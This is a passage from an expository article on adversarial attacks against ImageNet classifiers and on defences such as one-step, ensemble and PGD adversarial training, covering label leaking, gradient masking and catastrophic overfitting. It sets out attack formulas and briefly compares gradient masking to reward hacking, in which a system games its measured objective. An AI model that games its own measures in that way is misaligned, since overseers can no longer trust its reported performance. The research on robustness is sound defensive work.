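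The predicted label was a poor choice for training, though. A network trained that way classified 40.0% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, only slightly more than the 36.7% for a network without adversarial training, while training with a least-likely or random class gave about 72%. The paper does not explain this result, which is puzzling because the predicted label is usually the true one, and then the two versions of FGSM make exactly the same change.

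*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) disputes the advice to train on least-likely or random-class attacks, arguing that training needs strong attacks. It reports that FGSM caused more errors than either alternative, both in an ordinary network and in networks adversarially trained on any of the three attacks. That ranking does not seem to hold for Inception v3. Without adversarial training, its error rate was 70.5% under the one-step least-likely-class attack at ε = 16, slightly above FGSM's maximum of 69%. Even a strong attack is of little use for training if the network can learn to recognise its pattern.

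### Whether the true label is to blame

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017) questioned this explanation in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*. They trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 with the same algorithm, using only the one-step least-likely-class attack, which is computed without the true label. The network still scored higher on FGSM images at ε = 16 (95.2%) than on clean ones (92.3%). They concluded that label leaking is a natural result of adversarial training.

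They attribute it to a change in the network's gradients. Write $s$ for the pattern of signs that FGSM computes at the clean image $X$. If the attacker moves a distance $t$ in that direction, the loss changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} J(X + t s) = s \cdot \nabla_X J(X + t s).$$

At $t$ = 0 the loss is increasing, which is why FGSM chooses this direction. If the gradient changes enough along the way, the loss can start to decrease, and moving further then makes the image easier to classify. FGSM never recomputes the gradient, so it can overshoot the point where the loss is highest.

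Na and colleagues measured the correlation between the gradients at clean images and those at their FGSM versions, averaged over 128 test images. In an adversarially trained 20-layer network, the correlation fell quickly as ε grew and was slightly negative for ε between 1 and 3.

Some of the ImageNet results fit this account. In the main experiment, accuracy against the one-step least-likely-class attack rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8, and in another run it rose from 73.8% to 76.1%. Larger changes to the images should lower accuracy, and with 50,000 images these increases are too big to be chance. Overshooting can explain them, but a leak cannot easily do so because the attack never uses the true label.

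But the true label still matters. Na and colleagues' network scored 90.7% on least-likely-class images at ε = 16, below its clean accuracy of 92.3%. Only FGSM, which used the true label at test time, raised accuracy above the clean level, to 95.2%. For that to happen, the network must have correctly classified some images that it had got wrong when they were clean, amounting to at least 2.9% of the test set. The obvious source of the extra information is the perturbation. The two explanations therefore seem compatible. If training reshapes the loss so that a full step computed from the true label ends where the network rates that label as likely, the step reveals the label.

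In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) tested directly whether a network can infer a label from an FGSM change. They used CIFAR-10 networks that had undergone catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse during one-step adversarial training in which accuracy against iterative attacks drops to almost zero while accuracy against the training attack rises. They gave each image a random label, applied the FGSM change for that label, and checked whether the network predicted it. Random guessing would match the label 10% of the time, and FGSM is supposed to push the network away from the label, but a network trained at ε = 16 predicted the random label for over 90% of images. For a network trained at ε = 8, the figure peaked at about 40%.

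The ability to recognise these changes was also concentrated in a small part of the network. When He and colleagues removed one of the 64 channels in the first layer of a network trained at ε = 8, accuracy on FGSM images fell from 99.3% to 13.0%, while accuracy on clean images changed by 0.4 points.

This is strong evidence that labels can leak in the way Kurakin and colleagues proposed, at least in small networks trained entirely on adversarial images. More recent work also suggests this. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* reports that label information from the changes to some images can carry over to other images. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added a penalty during training whenever the change to an image resembled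 the average change for its class, and the collapse did not occur. At the end of training at ε = 16, the network resisted a 50-step attack on 21% of images with the penalty and on none without it.

The gradients also change. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) compared the directions of a one-step and a ten-step attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained at ε = 8. Within 100 batches, the cosine between them fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so the two directions had become unrelated. Over the same batches, accuracy against the ten-step attack fell from 44% to 11%. Pan argues that the one-step attack has no effect after the collapse, so the network is in effect training on clean images. That is hard to reconcile with a network that predicts random labels from the attack's changes to the images, though the leak was much weaker at ε = 8 than at ε = 16 in the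 earlier experiment.

### Larger networks

Kurakin and colleagues tested their idea about network size by multiplying the number of filters in every layer of Inception v3 by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Filters are the small pattern detectors that make up most of the network. Doubling them roughly quadruples the number of parameters, because each filter also has twice as many inputs. At each size, they trained one network normally and another with the one-step least-likely-class attack.

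Larger networks were more accurate on clean images too, so Kurakin and colleagues measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial images divided by accuracy on clean ones. A ratio of 1 means the attack had no effect on accuracy, and a ratio above 1 is a warning sign of label leaking. In the FGSM experiment, the ratio was 88.7/76.6, or 1.16.

Networks trained without adversarial examples were most robust at an intermediate size. With adversarial training, robustness kept increasing with size, and at twice the normal number of filters the ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy approached 1 for one-step attacks. Larger networks usually resisted iterative attacks better too, but no network's ratio came close to 1 for those attacks.

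Making the network deeper also helped. An adversarially trained network with two more Inception blocks, the groups of layers that make up the network, reached 78.1% accuracy on clean images, nearly matching the original network with ordinary training. Its accuracy against the one-step least-likely-class attack at ε = 16 was 74.4%.

### Transfer and black-box attacks

The failure against iterative attacks matters less if an attacker has no access to the network's parameters and must make the images on a substitute. Kurakin and colleagues ran their transfer test, with 1,000 images at ε = 16, on the second Inception v3 and two more networks, an Inception v3 with a different activation function (ELU) and the newer Inception v4. The table shows what share of the images that fooled the first network also fooled each of the others.

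| Attack | Second Inception v3 | Inception v3 with ELU | Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Basic iterative | 46% | 45% | 33% |
| Least-likely-class, iterative | 13% | 13% | 9% |

The ranking depends partly on this selection. When Kurakin and colleagues counted errors on all the altered images, the second Inception v3 misclassified 52% of the FGSM images and 51% of those from the basic iterative method. The iterative method transferred less reliably, but it had fooled the first network more often, so the two error rates were nearly equal. The least-likely-class attack still had a much lower error rate of 32%, which includes images the network would have misclassified anyway.

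Kurakin and colleagues inferred that the poor transfer of iterative attacks gives indirect protection against black-box attacks. Adversarial training protects a network from one-step attacks, and the iterative attacks it fails to stop are less likely to work when the attacker has to make them on another network. This argument is stronger for the least-likely-class attack than for the basic iterative method, whose transfer rate of 46% is not low. All four networks in the experiment had ordinary training, so the results did not show how well the attacks would transfer to an adversarially trained network. In 2017, Na and colleagues found that iterative attacks transfer well between two adversarially trained networks.

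## How the ImageNet defence was re-examined and replaced, 2017–2026

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had expected their adversarially trained network to withstand black-box attacks. Kurakin and Goodfellow soon helped to show that this was wrong. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), they joined Tramèr and others in attacking the same Inception v3 network and found that its robustness to one-step attacks was misleading.

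### Two ways to lower the training loss

In one-step adversarial training, the network's parameters affect the loss twice. They determine how the network classifies an adversarial image, and they also determine the gradient that the attack uses to make that image. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that a flexible enough network can therefore reach a low loss in two ways:

- It can become robust, so that no image within ε of the clean one has a high loss.
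- It can make the attack weak. Images with a high loss still exist within ε, but a single gradient step no longer finds them.

In symbols, the attack is weak when

$$J(X^{adv}_{\text{one-step}}, y) \ll \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(X+\delta, y),$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel value. The training loss measures only the left-hand side, so it can be equally low in both cases.

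Tramèr and colleagues ran several least-likely-class attacks at ε = 16 to find out which had happened in 2016. The table gives top-1 error rates; those for the attacks are based on 10,000 images.

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, made on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
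| Two steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

The one-step attack raised the defended network's error rate by less than five points when it used that network's own gradient. The same attack using an undefended network's gradient raised the defended network's error rate to about 36%, without any knowledge of its parameters. Against an undefended network, as expected, the attack that used the network's own gradient did far more damage than one that used another network's.

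The last row is an attack that Tramèr and colleagues invented. It first moves every pixel value by α in a random direction, and then computes the gradient at the new point $X'$:

$$X' = X + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big), \qquad X^{adv} = X' + (\epsilon - \alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{X'} J(X', y_{true})\big).$$

This version pushes the image away from the true label. The version in the table instead moves it towards the least likely class, with α = 8, so half of the permitted change is random noise. It still fooled the defended network more than twice as often as the plain one-step attack. It even did better than two gradient steps, so a random first step helped the attack more than following the gradient at the clean image.

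This is gradient masking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* as breaking the attacker's optimiser without substantially moving the boundaries between classes. The malware classifiers that Biggio and colleagues attacked in 2013 had gradients close to zero. The defended 2016 network had a larger average gradient than the ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), but it pointed the wrong way. The cosine between the changes made by a one-step and a multi-step attack was 0.13 for the ordinary network and 0.02 for the defended one.

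Attack images made on the defended network were also weaker in themselves, fooling Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those made on the ordinary Inception v3. If the defended network had only learned to recognise the attack's patterns, images made on it should have fooled other networks just as often.

Tramèr and colleagues compare this failure to reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its formal objective through behaviour that its designers did not intend. The designers wanted a robust network and measured robustness by the loss on one-step images. Training lowered that loss largely by weakening the attack that produced the images. The comparison seems apt, even though an image classifier takes no actions, because the measure depended on the attack, which training could change.

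### Training on other networks' attacks

Tramèr and colleagues' remedy, ensemble adversarial training, generates some adversarial images using other networks with fixed parameters. The network being trained cannot weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradient. For each batch, the program randomly picks the current network or one of the fixed ones and computes the one-step attack on it.

They tested the method with one-step and iterative attacks generated on three networks not used in training. For Inception ResNet v2, another ImageNet network, the worst of these attacks caused an error rate of 44.4% after ordinary training, 34.5% after the 2016 kind of adversarial training and 27.0% after the ensemble kind. The error rate on clean images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%.

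The method did not help against an attacker with full knowledge of the network, and its protection against transferred attacks shrank as those attacks improved. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow made images with an iterative attack on a network they had trained against such attacks. An ensemble-trained Inception v3 was 47.1% accurate on these images, compared with 66.6% under earlier transferred attacks. In an April 2020 update, Tramèr and colleagues reported that their most robust network was 22% accurate at ε = 16 under the best transferred attack, by Wu and colleagues. The poor transfer of iterative attacks in 2016 therefore depended on the details of the attack and on the network used to make the images, and was not a general property of such attacks.

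### The NIPS 2017 competition

Researchers who test their own defences may choose attacks that are too weak. To get independent tests, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio organised a competition for the 2017 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS). It had three tracks:

- Non-targeted attacks had to cause any misclassification.
- Targeted attacks had to produce a label chosen by the organisers.
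- Defences had to classify the attacked images correctly.

The final round drew 91, 65 and 107 entries respectively. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 secret images, with ε set at random to 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch of 100, and then ran every defence on the results. Attacks could not query the defences. An attack scored a point each time it fooled a defence on an image, and a defence scored one for each correct label. With $A$ as the set of attacks and $N$ as the number of images, the average and worst-case scores of a defence $d$ were

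$$\frac{1}{|A|N}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(X_k)) = y_k\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{a \in A}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big[d(a(X_k)) = y_k\big],$$

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if not. Only the average counted towards the ranking.

TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks. Its attacks added momentum to the basic iterative method. Instead of following only the current gradient, each step follows a running total,

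$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_X J(X_t, y_{true})}{\lVert \nabla_X J(X_t, y_{true}) \rVert_1},$$

in which μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. This steadies the direction of the attack and makes it less closely fitted to one network. TSAIL's non-targeted attack succeeded 78.2% of the time, while the organisers' FGSM baseline managed 34.6%. In 2016 FGSM had transferred best of the three attacks that Kurakin and colleagues compared, but a better iterative method easily overtook it.

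TSAIL's defence used a second network to estimate the adversarial noise and subtract it from the image before classification. Its accuracy averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against the most effective attack. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, ranked only 24th by average accuracy. It randomly altered each image before passing it to Tramèr and colleagues' ensemble-trained network.

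The worst case matters more for security because a real attacker would use whichever attack works best. The ensemble-trained network on its own led the first development round with 95.3%. Tramèr and colleagues then released it publicly, so competitors could compute attacks on it directly. In the final round its average fell to 77.3%, with a worst case of 1.9%.

### Training on iterative attacks

The approach that eventually replaced one-step training on ImageNet came from Mądry and colleagues, who had already made it work on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

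$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, X+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer minimum is the choice of parameters θ that does best against such changes on average. If the attack used in training comes close to the inner maximum, a network can no longer lower its loss just by weakening the attack.

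Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so they approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Their version of PGD is the basic iterative method from *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, but starts from a random point within ε of the clean image. This requires more computation, because training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of attack steps.

Kannan and colleagues applied this to ImageNet in 2018, again using Inception v3. Training took about six days on 53 machines. They measured accuracy under the strongest of several white-box attacks that aimed at particular wrong classes, with ε up to 16. The network scored 3.9%, which was better than the 1.5% for the 2016 network and 1.3% for ensemble adversarial training, but still too low for a usable defence.

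Kannan and colleagues seemed to do much better with a method called adversarial logit pairing. Logits are the raw class scores that a network converts into probabilities. The method adds a penalty to the loss when a clean image and its adversarial version get different logits. It raised accuracy under attack to 27.9%, but they had tested it with attacks of at most ten steps. Later in 2018, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye ran an attack for many more steps and reduced the accuracy to 0.6%.

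Xie and colleagues had more lasting success with multi-step training on ImageNet in 2019. In their 2020 update, Tramèr and colleagues described the resulting white-box robustness as plausible and said the approach superseded their own ensemble method.

### Repairing one-step training

Multi-step training required a lot of computation, which gave researchers a reason to return to one-step attacks. In 2020 Wong and colleagues found that one-step training could work after all if each attack started from a random point. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021) describes the method: the program draws a random change of up to ε for every pixel value, takes one gradient step of 1.25ε from there, and clips the result back to within ε. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's test on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, a network trained this way classified 43.6% of images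 correctly under a 50-step attack with ten random restarts.

Tramèr and colleagues had tried something similar on MNIST in 2017, but their network scored only 18.0% against a 20-step attack. They later attributed Wong and colleagues' success to better step sizes and stopping training early.

Early stopping helps because it can end training before a network suddenly loses its robustness to iterative attacks. He and colleagues studied this failure, called catastrophic overfitting. In an example from Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, a CIFAR-10 network trained with plain FGSM at ε = 8 lost its robustness after about 13 of 200 passes through the training data. A random start delays this failure but does not prevent it. According to a study they cite, plain FGSM training failed above ε = 6 and the random-start version above ε = 9.

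When catastrophic overfitting begins, accuracy on FGSM images jumps, which resembles label leaking. The two can occur together, as the random-label experiment by He and colleagues showed, but they are different problems. In label leaking, the network infers the label from the perturbation, while the defining sign of catastrophic overfitting is the loss of robustness to a stronger attack. Removing label leaking is not enough to make a network robust. The 2016 network trained on the least-likely-class attack scored lower on that attack than on clean images, so it showed no sign of label leaking, yet it had almost no resistance to iterative attacks.

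Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also found that, after the collapse, a new class boundary appeared along the FGSM direction, so a small step fooled the network but a full step did not. This fits Na and colleagues' account of label leaking, in which FGSM overshoots the point of highest loss.

### ImageNet robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training has remained the standard defence. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) call it the most effective one currently available. Researchers now usually test ImageNet networks at ε = 4 with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) gives results on 1,000 validation images for four strong networks, all of which had three-step adversarial training at ε = 4.

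| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Kurakin and colleagues' main 2016 design scored 8.0% at the same ε of 4 under the iterative least-likely-class attack, so the progress is large. But 4 is only a quarter of the largest ε they tested.

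RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists a similar best result. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed its 30 ImageNet networks, of which the most robust scored 78.8% on clean images and 62.1% under AutoAttack. That network is a version of Swin-L with MeanSparse, an extra step applied after training. Its true accuracy under attack may be slightly lower, because an attack adapted to MeanSparse cut the score of a similar CIFAR-10 network from 75.3% to 73.1%. But the newest networks on the leaderboard date from 2024, and larger ones trained on more data probably do better.

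Bunzel mainly examined how much these defences reduced accuracy on clean images. The 30 robust networks were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. The 2016 network lost only 0.8 points, but it had gained almost no robustness to iterative attacks. Bunzel took many of the ordinary networks' accuracies from published papers and model collections, so differences in training methods also affect the comparison.

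The four networks in the table seem to support Kurakin and colleagues' guess that robustness to iterative attacks needs larger networks, although ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule than the others. Wang (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, likewise attributes some recent gains on ImageNet to larger models such as Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similar trend across 36 vision models. Attack success fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. However, their attacks altered images in ways such as shifting colours, adding geometric masks and changing styles, and none used a gradient. The result shows that larger models cope better with unusual images, but they may not resist an attacker who calculates the most damaging change.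 Zimmerli and colleagues suggest testing gradient attacks in future work.

### The case for a toy game

In 2018, Goodfellow described bounded pixel changes as a toy game, and his description applies to all these results. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged this in their paper and explained that they limited pixel changes because doing so makes defences easier to compare.

Robustness to one kind of attack also carries over poorly to other tasks. Wang, Mo and colleagues note that a network trained to resist a limit on each pixel's change often does worse when the limit applies to the total size of the change instead. Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks divide images into categories as people do. They generated 1,008 images, on each of which two of four robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched people's choices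 about half the time. The average had to be half, because exactly one of the two networks can agree with any choice. A more informative test used 17 other robust networks that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Even so, bounded changes are worth studying because the rules are precise enough for others to check a claim and disprove it. Tramèr and colleagues could expose the weakness of the 2016 defence because they attacked the same network under the same limit. A looser definition of an attack would have left room to dispute their result. The competition's organisers also saw a long-term safety reason, since similar weaknesses might one day let an attacker take control of much more powerful AI systems.

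The toy game, which limits the attacker to changes within ε, is also easier for the defender than the real one. An attacker with no limit can still make those changes, so a network cannot be more accurate against unrestricted attacks than against the best bounded attack. The most robust ImageNet network on the leaderboard still gets about 38% of images wrong when no pixel value may change by more than 4 out of 255.
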